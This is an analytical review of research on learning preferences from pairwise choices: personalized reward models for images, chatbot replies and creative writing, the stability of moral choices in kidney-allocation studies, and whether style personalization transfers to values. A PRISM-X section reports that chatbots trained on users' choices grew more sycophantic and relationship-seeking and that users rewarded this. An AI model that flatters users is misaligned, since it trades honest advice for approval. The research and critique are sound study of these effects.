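The clearest evidence that personal weights help comes from a study of AI-generated images. Bai and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of users' choices between two images generated from the same prompt. They began with about 500 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood. Most users provide far too little data to fit a weight for each attribute, so the researchers compressed the attributes into 50 features. They then set aside 50 choices from each of 631 users and fitted the weights on the rest.

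The personalized model predicted 77% of the unseen choices, and a model with the same weights for everyone predicted 70%. Guessing would get 50%, so shared taste adds about 20 points and personal taste about 8. Personalization improved accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 points in every group of users, from those with 11 to 20 training choices to those with more than 60. But the test included only users with at least 61 choices on record, and most had more than 110, far more than a writing assistant would get by asking a new user ten questions.

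In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (November 2026), Eldagla, Rane and colleagues found no such gain for chatbot answers. They used comparisons from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers to value-laden prompts, and from Community Alignment, which has 15,000 participants from five countries. Like Bai and colleagues, the researchers split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They then deleted the personal part and checked how many unseen choices the model still predicted.

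On Community Alignment, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. On both datasets, a user's own weights did no better than those of another user picked at random. Eldagla and colleagues also fitted personal weights for 60 people who were new to the model. With five choices from each person, these weights did 1.2 points worse than the shared ones, and they did no better even with 50.

Too little data per person doesn't seem to explain this, because users with at least 250 comparisons showed no gain either. The method can also detect personal taste when it is strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues invented users with conflicting tastes, and each user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points. When they planted opposite artificial preferences in the real PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They say the lack of gain does not mean people have no individual preferences. Real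 preferences may be weaker than the planted ones, or the model's representation of answers may not capture them.

The second explanation could reconcile the two studies. Bai and colleagues built their features from descriptions of visual style, and many Pick-a-Pic users were probably choosing between styles. Eldagla and colleagues took theirs from an existing reward model trained to score answers for people in general, so those features may not capture differences that please one user and annoy another. Eldagla and colleagues also used a stricter test. They held out whole turns of conversation, so that a model could not benefit from having seen the same answers in training, while Bai and colleagues held out individual pairs.

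Eldagla and colleagues also found that a formatting error had inflated the results of LoRe, an earlier reward factorization method. Its code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the rejected answer from its formatting alone. Testing on held-out pairs had not revealed the error because those pairs were formatted the same way. Once the researchers corrected the formatting, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

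Even a correct average can hide that a model serves some users much better than others. Goree, Khoo and Crandall warned of this in *Correct for Whom?* (2023), which studied models that predict which photographs people find attractive. They asked 165 people to compare 100 pairs of photographs each, taken from a standard benchmark with a score for every photograph. Participants could choose a photograph, or say that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither or found the two too different to compare. The benchmark's scores predicted 43% of the answers on average, ranging from 29% to 57.5% across individuals. Age, gender, education and the other recorded characteristics explained very little of the disagreement.

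They then fitted a personalized model to 20 pairs from each person and tested it on the other 80. Average accuracy barely changed, but the standard deviation across people nearly doubled, from 6.5 points to 12.9. Personalization improved predictions for some people and worsened them for others.

Chance alone could explain the range of benchmark scores. With 80 test pairs per person, it would produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 points and a similar range even if the benchmark suited everybody equally well. Chance can't explain the 12.9 points after personalization, so that part of the warning is stronger. Goree and colleagues advise against judging personalized models by benchmark scores and recommend studies with the particular people who will use them. The model they tested dates from 2017. Bai and colleagues' newer model did better on average in every group of users, but group averages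 don't show how many people would have been better off with the shared weights.

### Taste in writing

The large tests for writing measure whether a model can recognize what many readers prefer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or obvious departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair went into the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner and the texts did not differ greatly in length.

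Standard reward models picked the winner only 52.7% of the time, although they reach 95% on a well-known benchmark where the worse answer often contains a factual error, a safety violation or a failure to follow instructions. The researchers conclude that these models learn mainly to detect errors. Language models from 2025 that were given both texts and asked to choose picked the winner 53.9% of the time. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses did best, picking the winner 81.8% of the time in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

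The 52.7% is an average over only four models, one of them designed for mathematics. Two of them have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The researchers also did not fully control for length, since the winning English texts varied in length about three times as much as the losing ones. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but none of the four models came near the accuracy that such models reach when judging errors.

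Standard reward models can do much better if they learn from readers' choices between stories. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. They counted the story with more votes as the winner, and only used pairs in which the winner was posted later, so it could not have won by being visible for longer. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. After training on 43,827 pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model agreed with the readers on 78% of 2,480 new pairs. The best language model without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73%.

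Careful selection of pairs mattered more than quantity. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about timing levelled off at 65%. Another, trained on more than a million pairs with that rule but without balancing for length, reached 70% and usually preferred the longer story. In both cases the extra pairs shared a bias, so adding more of them did not help.

Writing out reasoning before choosing lowered the accuracy of Fein and colleagues' models to 72%, whereas *Beyond Correctness* found that reasoning raised accuracy. The two studies used different texts, readers and ways of training models to reason, so they don't settle whether reasoning helps a model judge style.

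Neither benchmark tests whether a model has learned one user's taste. A user who prefers a dry story that Reddit readers ignored isn't mistaken, but if a model predicted that choice, LitBench would count the prediction as an error.

### What counts as validation

A personalized style model should be tested on how well it predicts choices by the same user that it has not seen, because the user is the authority on their own taste. Even high agreement with annotators, Reddit readers or the average of five raters can't replace this test.

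Tests of personalized output can also leave out the user. Bai and colleagues used their fitted weights to generate new images for all 631 users. GPT-5.5 judged the images using a profile it had written from ten of each user's past choices, and it chose them over ordinary images 63% of the time. The users never saw the images, so this result shows only that the images matched the profiles, which may not have matched the users' tastes. Shenfeld and colleagues did ask real users, who preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time.

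Bai and colleagues divided each user's existing history into training and test choices, so the model may have predicted some choices from others that the user made afterwards. If taste changes, this is a weaker test than predicting later choices from earlier ones. The undergraduates in Pugach and colleagues' study rearranged their favourites within two weeks, and some of Wilson's students liked their posters less within a month. To validate a style technique in the sense that matters to its user, a developer has to return after some time, offer the user new pairs and count how many of the new choices the model predicts.

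## What happens when moral choices are collected the same way

Researchers who study moral choices have already asked the same people the same questions more than once. Their field, moral preference elicitation, usually uses pairwise comparison, the method Thurstone used to measure how serious people think different crimes are. The questions are mostly about whom to spare in a car crash or which patient should get a kidney.

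### From car crashes to kidneys

The best-known collection of moral choices is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car that would kill someone whatever it did and asked whom it should spare. Millions of people around the world answered. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed using such answers to decide what a car does. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes a system in which the car scores each option with a weighted sum, as in reward factorization, and takes the one with the highest score. But the system has only one set of weights, which combines the preferences of everyone who answered. Using a single set seems right for a car, because the people it might hit did not choose the car.

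Freedman and colleagues used people's choices only to break ties in a kidney exchange, where patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants, and sometimes several sets of swaps tie. Each participant judged all 28 pairs of eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Age counted most, though people sometimes passed over a younger patient who drank heavily and had had cancer.

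### Asking the same person again

People almost always take surveys of this kind only once, so the results can't show whether they would give the same answers next week. To test this, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another. Each session contained 60 pairs of kidney patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Many dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

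Every session repeated six of the pairs, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognize. They designed three pairs to be uncontroversial and three to be controversial. In one controversial pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents, had waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and was obese. The answers split 53% to 47%.

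Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. In Study Two, average stability was 99.0–99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8–87.9% on the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six. In Study One, where the patients had four features instead of five, stability was about 99% on the uncontroversial pairs and 90–95% on the others.

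These percentages are higher than the chance that a person gives the same answer twice, as with the user who picks the plain paragraph 69% of the time. Someone who flipped a coin for each of 20 answers would count as about 59% stable. On the controversial pairs in Study Two, the reported averages imply that two answers from the same person matched about 73% to 88% of the time. The undergraduates who ranked pictures twice kept 69% to 85% of their choices, so people do not seem clearly less stable about ethics than about taste.

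Boerstler and colleagues looked for the causes of these changed answers. Accidental responses explain little, because participants in Study Two had to confirm every choice and, when asked to confirm, changed fewer than 2% of their choices on the repeated pairs. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes either, since people took longer on the controversial pair above when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they stuck to it (9.1 seconds). The difficulty of comparing many features at once isn't enough alone to explain them. One uncontroversial pair also differed in all five features, yet people's answers to it were 99% stable, presumably because four of the five features favoured the same patient.

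The best predictor of stability was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and calculated the difference between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, people with a smaller difference gave less stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). Thurstone had assumed the same pattern when he used reversals to measure distance.

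### Noise, a change of mind or a different rule

A person could also change how they decide. To test for this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then counted how often two models of the same person picked the same patient across all possible pairs. For comparison, they did the same with models of different people and with simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error.

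| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of an invented participant with a fixed rule | 88% | 89% |
| Two sessions of the same real person | 81% | 80% |
| Two different people | 75% | 73% |

Even for invented participants who followed a fixed rule, the models differed on more than a tenth of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule. Models of real people differed more, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the invented participants never wavered, so a real person who kept the same rule and wavered only on close calls would also produce models that differ more.

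Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves across sessions only slightly more than with strangers. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves drew on one session each. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably be wider.

Suppose a participant gives the kidney to Patient A on Monday and to Patient B on Thursday. The dataset contains the same two rows whatever the reason for the change, but how the developer should treat them depends on the reason. The participant may find the two patients almost equally deserving, so that a passing thought decides each answer. The difference is then noise, and the developer should average the answers. Or the participant may have judged hundreds of pairs and concluded that waiting time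 matters less than they first thought. The developer should then use the later answers, because averaging would mix in a view the participant has given up. Or the participant may have weighed all five features on Monday but, being tired, looked only at years of life on Thursday. In that case the earlier answers are probably the better record of what they value.

In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a partial way to tell changes in how people decide from noise. They analysed the answers of 404 people who chose between kidney patients, each described by eight features, in three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. If these changes were only noise, the time between two sessions should not affect how often their answers disagree. Instead, the models fitted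 to a person's sessions agreed less as the gap grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 least stable people, a model fitted to one session also predicted choices less accurately the further ahead they were, clearly so in three of four tests. Some people therefore seem to change how they decide, though their answers also contain a good deal of noise.

The most stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues say this could be mental fatigue, which a developer should ignore, or people working out what they really think, which a developer should follow. They conclude that choices alone can't show which it is, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

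### When a program chooses the moral questions

In active learning, a program chooses its own questions. If it picks each one to learn as much as possible, it will tend to pick close calls, as the example of plainness and humour showed. In the kidney studies, people wavered most on these questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes active learning a bad choice for ethics. Active learning usually assumes that the rater's preferences are stable, that their answers contain little noise, and that the program is fitting the right kind of model.

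They violated each assumption in simulations with invented raters and compared two active methods with choosing questions at random. One method selects the pair closest to its current dividing line between choosing A and choosing B. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of the rater's preferences and selects questions to reduce that uncertainty.

Wavering on close calls did little harm, and the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning. It did worse when the rater's weights varied from one answer to the next, and then beat random questioning only if the variation was small.

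In other simulations, the rater changed preferences partway through by simplifying, adding to or replacing their rule. With few features, the Bayesian method recovered and soon overtook random questioning. With many features and a drastic change, both active methods did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit preferences the rater no longer held.

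Active learning also lost its advantage when the program fitted a very different kind of rule from the one the rater used. Suppose a rater gives priority to anyone who has waited more than six years, and otherwise picks whoever will gain more years of life. A weighted sum can't represent that cut-off, so well-chosen questions only help the program find the best weighted sum sooner, and it still won't match the rater's rule.

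Such rules seem to be common. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites a qualitative study of kidney decisions, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which 10 of 20 participants used cut-offs or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. Kitch and Shah prove that in the worst case, the best weighted sum is about as inaccurate as guessing, even if improving a feature never counts against an option. In their test on real hotel ratings, a more flexible method predicted better than a weighted sum, but the gain was modest compared with the noise.

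The simulations can't show how often real raters behave in these ways. In the kidney studies, much of the instability was on close choices, which the Bayesian method tolerates. But some people changed how they decided. A developer should therefore include some random questions and repeat a few old ones to find out which kind of rater they have.

### Indecision and the majority

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions from earlier studies of people about which patient should receive a kidney. In one test, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. Each model answered every pair 60 times, and the share of answers that went against the majority ranged from 0.2% to 6.2% across models.

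These figures compare each group with its own majority, so a low percentage doesn't mean that a model agreed with people. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more. The figures also compare many people with one model asked many times. A single person asked 60 times would probably be quite consistent too, and the 17.3% combines disagreement between people with inconsistency in each person's answers, as Thurstone's data did. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would in practice consult one system repeatedly. That is a good reason to care about the difference, since a system that always gives the same answer hides the fact that people disagree.

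Dickerson and colleagues measured hesitation directly by adding the option of flipping a coin. People chose it regularly, but most of the models almost never did. When the researchers reworded the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", the models still rarely chose it.

After training on 3,960 human decisions that included coin flips, four smaller models began to choose the coin. But more than 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the person had made a choice instead of flipping, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

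Hesitation can mean at least two things, and a fitted difference near zero doesn't show which. A rater may think the patients have equal claims, so a lottery would be fair. Or the rater may be torn between considerations they can't weigh against each other, and would want to think longer or ask someone else. The distinction hardly matters when a user can't choose between two paragraphs. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients care about the outcome even if the rater is indifferent.

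Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn one person's moral preferences from a few examples. For each of 132 people, they put 20 of the person's decisions in the prompt and asked eight language models to predict the other 20. The models were right 51–64% of the time, and four of the eight did worse with the examples than without them. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82.4% of the time, and a decision tree 76.6%.

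Twenty answers were enough to learn a good deal about how someone makes these choices. The task was unusually easy, though, because each patient was described by three features and the network only had to learn how a person weighed them. A reward model for written advice also has to learn which features are relevant. The language models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of examples.

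### How the wording changes the answer

Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* get the kidney, not whom they would give it to. Such differences in wording can matter. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues compared factual questions with questions about whether something breaks a rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a dog policy for an apartment building and a comment policy for an online forum. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

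One group of online workers said whether an item had each of three features, without knowing the rule. The researchers recorded a violation if a worker reported any of the three. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. For each rule, 20 people per group judged each of 2,000 items. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result, but the factual questions produced more violations under all four rules. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15–20 points for meals and dogs. It remained when the researchers told the first group what the judgments were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school.

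Models trained on the factual answers were also harsher, predicting violations where people who knew the rule had found none. They lost about as much accuracy as they would have if 50–95% of the training data had been thrown away. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong judgment could harm someone. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for why people who knew the rule found fewer violations. They treat those people's judgments as correct, which makes sense if the goal is to predict how people apply rules. The judgments wouldn't necessarily be correct if the goal were to predict whether the meal contained too much sugar.

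These were yes-or-no labels, but pairwise comparisons could have the same problem. People may choose different replies when asked "Which reply is more insulting?" than when asked "Which reply should the forum remove?" A developer who trains on answers to the first question may get a stricter moderator than they intended.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of wording a question about pairs of people, with language models as the judges. The models read about two equally qualified people who differed in characteristics such as race or gender, and said either who was *likely* to be chosen or who *should* be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two equally an average of 55 percentage points more often when asked who should be chosen. GPT-5.5 treated them equally 14 points less often with that wording, although the difference almost vanished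 when the researchers dropped an instruction to pick one person.

When the models had to pick one of the two, all six favoured whoever came first in the list. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that changing only the order of presentation changed a model's ranking of moral principles, or made it inconsistent, in 26 of 30 sets of dilemmas. People show similar order effects, so it matters that Boerstler and colleagues swapped their patients' positions. With the swap, any tendency to pick the patient on the left would add noise. If Patient A had always been on the left, that tendency would have given participants a shared bias in Patient A's favour.

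### Whether the choices were right

Suppose a rater always denies the kidney to the patient with a criminal record, however minor the crime and however long the patient has waited. Boerstler and colleagues would find this rater stable. A small model could predict the rater's choices from a handful of examples, and if enough people agreed, the rater would be in the majority. All of these studies compare choices with other choices, so none of them could show that the rater was treating the patient unjustly.

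*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises the same problem for researchers who use the Moral Machine to test ethical behaviour, and asks how anyone can know whether the option a system chooses is actually moral.

Designers can leave people's prejudices out of the data, but doing so is an ethical choice that the data can't justify. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) considers what designers should do if people in some region favour one ethnic group. A self-driving car that copied their choices would be biased. If the designers leave ethnicity out, the car no longer reflects what people there prefer. The kidney studies described here did not tell participants the patients' race. That was surely right, but the researchers had to decide it before collecting any comparisons.

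## Testing whether style techniques carry over to values

Suppose a developer has a program that learns which paragraphs a user likes, and wants to use it to learn what the user thinks is right. Asking whether the technique "transfers" combines two questions: whether it still predicts the user's choices, and whether a model that predicts those choices has learned what the user thinks is right.

For paragraphs in a diary, testing whether a model predicts the user's choices also tests whether it favors the right paragraphs, because the target is what the user likes. But for the user who quarrelled with their sister, the predicted choice can differ from the right one. A model could predict perfectly that this user will choose the answer that excuses them, even though the user may owe the sister an apology.

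### The case for personalizing values

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a reward model fitted to everyone's choices serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on the pooled choices favours directness, which doesn't suit the other 40%. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

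Gârbacea applies the same argument to moral and political views, where averaging can't be neutral. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea admits the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, but concludes from it that every way of combining preferences involves a choice of values. Most raters in current datasets are English-speaking, Western and educated, so a pooled score spreads their norms to everyone else. Personalization would let people live by their own values.

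One objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea replies that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that a good model would treat the changeable ones differently. Another objection is that a detailed profile of someone's values and weaknesses would make them easier to manipulate. Gârbacea takes this seriously but answers that pushing everyone towards the majority's norms is also manipulation.

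Gârbacea's proposal would let models adapt freely to each user's preferred style, tone and length. On value-laden topics, models could adapt only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the model has learned about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of content that harms other people would stay the same for everyone.

The argument against averaging is strong, and anyone who prefers a pooled score has to explain why the majority's values should win. But a person's own score isn't necessarily a better guide to what is right. The 40% who disagree with the majority on a moral question may have different values or may share a mistake, and their choices would look the same either way. Gârbacea also calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses, but counts only users. The proposal would allow personalized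 advice about the quarrel, with safeguards, because the advice is value-laden, but would also forbid it because it may harm the sister. Letting the user correct their own profile wouldn't protect her.

### The same method for films and moral dilemmas

Personalizing values is useful only if programs can predict moral choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) applied the same method to taste and ethics. In one experiment, 449 people each made 20 choices between films, answering "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" In the other, 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in everyday dilemmas, answering "Which action is more ethical or understandable?"

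A language model wrote reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed them into ten named features, such as emotional depth for films and social harmony for dilemmas. The program fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, with one weight per feature. For comparison, it fitted another model with ten features picked at random from the numbers that represent the text. Each model learned from all but one of a person's choices and predicted the one left out. Predictions from the named features were more accurate than those from the random ones, by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas.

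The method helped predict moral choices at least as much as it helped predict taste. Part of the gain may come from views that most people share, because the method was compared with random features, not with a single set of weights for everyone. The question about dilemmas is also imprecise, since an action can be understandable without being ethical.

Some participants also saw what the program had inferred from each choice and could keep or remove each inference. These corrections raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas. For films, they did not measurably improve accuracy, yet people clearly preferred the summaries of their taste that used their corrections. People can evidently prefer a summary that predicts their choices no better than the alternative, so a developer can't validate a profile of someone's values just by asking them whether it looks right.

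### What people preferred two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whole chatbots on the people whose preferences had trained them. These people had taken part in PRISM, one of the two datasets on which Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights. Two years after giving their original preferences, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to judge new answers. When the researchers showed them what they had originally written about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

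Each participant compared four chatbots:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1, with no further training
- the same model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices pooled together
- the same model trained on those choices, but with an added component for each user
- a model with a written description of the user in its instructions

The individually trained model works much like reward factorization, except that each user's weights combine shared blocks of numbers instead of features of an answer. The program places the result in front of the user's message, so different users can get different answers to the same question. Training also included a generic user, which made the model learn what people have in common.

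Participants held four conversations. One could be about anything, one was about something that reflected their values, such as religion or family, and one was about something controversial in their community. The fourth was about their emotional wellbeing, which the original PRISM study had not asked for. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message, saw four unlabelled answers in random positions and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four chatbots for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100.

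| Chatbot | Chosen first | Rating compared with generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Individually trained | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on comparisons helped, even after two years. Training on pooled choices gave most of the benefit, and individual training added only 1.46 points out of 100. The final rankings showed no statistically significant difference between the two trained models. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share more preferences than one might expect, and that pooled training may already be partly personal because people who ask about the same subject may want similar answers.

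Chatbots personalized with written descriptions did worse than chatbots with no personalization, though this may not apply to better models. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and did not optimize the instructions. The chatbots given written descriptions also gave the shortest answers.

The trained models' advantage did not differ significantly between the four kinds of conversation on any measure of preference, but the estimates are imprecise. People's odds of choosing the individually trained model over the generic one were 1.18 times as high in conversations about values as in unguided ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.65. The advantage could be somewhat smaller or a good deal larger when people discuss their values.

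### What the trained models had learned

The models learned, among other things, to write longer answers. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model, and each additional 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose an answer. At that rate, 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%. The odds actually rose by 31% for the pooled model and 46% for the individual one, so length could account for most of the pooled model's advantage and more than half of the individual model's. Kirk and colleagues found that the individual model kept a significant advantage after they adjusted for length.

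Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two chatbots on sycophancy and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which includes claiming shared experiences and acting like a friend. They also scored 0.46 points higher on specificity.

Participants gave higher ratings to responses that were more specific, sycophantic or relationship-seeking, even after the researchers accounted for length. One extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.25 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. If these associations are causal, the added specificity raised the trained models' ratings by about 2.2 points, the added sycophancy by 1.1 and the added relationship-seeking by 0.7.

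This comparison pooled the two trained models, so it doesn't show whether individual training makes sycophancy worse. The original PRISM participants had rated answers to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement encourages sycophancy. PRISM-X can't test that suspicion because it had no models trained on strangers' ratings for comparison.

### Why simulated users are poor stand-ins

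Researchers often test personalized models on simulated users because real ones are expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the participant's demographics and what they had written about themselves.

The simulation reproduced the overall popularity of the four chatbots almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting individual preferences, which is what matters for personalization. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite chatbot 40% of the time when it read that person's real conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

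Simulated users were especially unlike real ones on moral and political subjects. Real people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, while simulated users chose safer topics, such as remote work and universal basic income. The simulated users were also far more agreeable towards the chatbots, and favoured whichever one came first in their prompt. A method could therefore pass a simulated test without being tested on the disagreements that make values hard to personalize. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since developed better ways of simulating people.

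### What similar gains across subjects show

PRISM-X answers the question about prediction fairly well. Models trained on people's old comparisons wrote new answers that those people preferred, including on religion and politics. This could have failed if people's moral preferences had changed too much in two years or depended too heavily on the details of each case.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of whether the models reached the target, because it measured only participants' preferences, whatever the subject. As in the example of the quarrel, we can infer from such choices only the sum of how much better an answer is (*v*) and how far bias shifts the choice (*b*). The 46% rise in the odds for the individually trained model corresponds to a score difference of 0.38, which could mean that its answers were 0.38 better, 0.38 more flattering or some mixture of the two. The total was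 similar in all four kinds of conversation, but the mixture may have differed. For example, flattery might do no harm in a chat about football but account for most of the gain in a chat about a divorce.

One would also expect similar gains if the models had mainly learned a style. People may prefer longer, friendlier and more specific answers on any subject, and the trained models' advantage did not shrink significantly on emotional wellbeing, which their training data had not targeted. PRISM-X may therefore show only that a learned style carries over into conversations about values, not that the models learned anyone's values.

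A high user rating isn't evidence that an answer was right, even on controversial subjects. A defender of personalization could say that no better measure exists for these subjects, since a company that overruled its users' preferences would be imposing its own. This is a good reason not to train a chatbot to correct people's views on abortion. But many conversations about values also depend on things that someone could check later. For example, users are the final judges of whether a reply about stress comforted them, but their rating doesn't determine whether its advice will work.

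### When style and values point to different answers

Participants in PRISM-X judged whole answers, so their ratings mixed style and values. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately separated the two. They distinguish deep values, which people endorse on reflection, from shallow preferences, which people simply have. They suggest that disagreements about shallow preferences are more likely to be faultless, meaning that neither side is mistaken.

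In one of their examples, an invented user chooses between AI tools for reviewing contracts. The user always picks a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects past errors and always works the same way. After seeing a series of these choices, a language model has to predict which tool the user would pick if one avoided harm but always worked the same way, and the other corrected past errors and adapted to its user.

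Nine language models followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate barely changed between 5 and 40 examples. This is unsurprising, because every example fits both explanations equally well, which is another failure of identifiability. An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem, because a model that had learned only to favour adaptable tools would predict every choice correctly as long as the old pairing continued.

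No real user made these choices, so the 30% measures what the models assume when the data are ambiguous. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one, and that values and style are rarely so perfectly linked in real choices. But even telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. The models did well when the researchers named the values, so the difficulty seems to be inferring values from choices. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

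Spelling out the user's values doesn't fully solve the problem. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six models a user's profile and asked which of two answers that user would prefer. Four were general language models acting as judges, and two were reward models trained on comparisons. Each profile combined about 200 value statements, taken from a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, with four invented style preferences, such as warm or cold.

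The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time with the full profile, but more than 99% with only the relevant statements. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style. The models favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points when they weren't told which mattered more. They still favoured it when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the longer list of values did not cause the preference.

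Ghate and colleagues used answers written by GPT-4o and had no real users choose between them. A user might well prefer a warm answer they disagree with to a cold one they agree with. Still, a developer who applies a style technique to values should expect the model to pick up style first.

### Judging success by something other than preference

Two studies of values did not ask people which answer they liked. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used what each person saw in a text as the standard. In the study, 1,079 people in the United States each judged 30 posts from a set of 5,211 from the social network X. They rated how strongly each post expressed each of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's system, including tradition, achievement and humility. Everyone who rated one post about invisible disabilities agreed that it expressed concern for others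 and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

Two people's ratings of the same post had an average correlation of only 0.20. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.17 with people's, which rose to 0.29 after training on the posts that people agreed about most. When the researchers added each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, it rose to 0.33. They had chosen the questions that best captured how people differed in a pilot study, in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts. As in PRISM-X, most of the improvement came from learning what people share, with a little more from learning about the individual.

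Personalization works here because a person asked how much humility they see in a post has something close to rater authority. That authority is incomplete, since Epstein and colleagues first trained participants on practice posts with correct answers and turned away anyone who got fewer than two of four clear cases right. Although the study is about values, participants reported how a post struck them, much as they would with a painting, rather than judging whether humility was called for.

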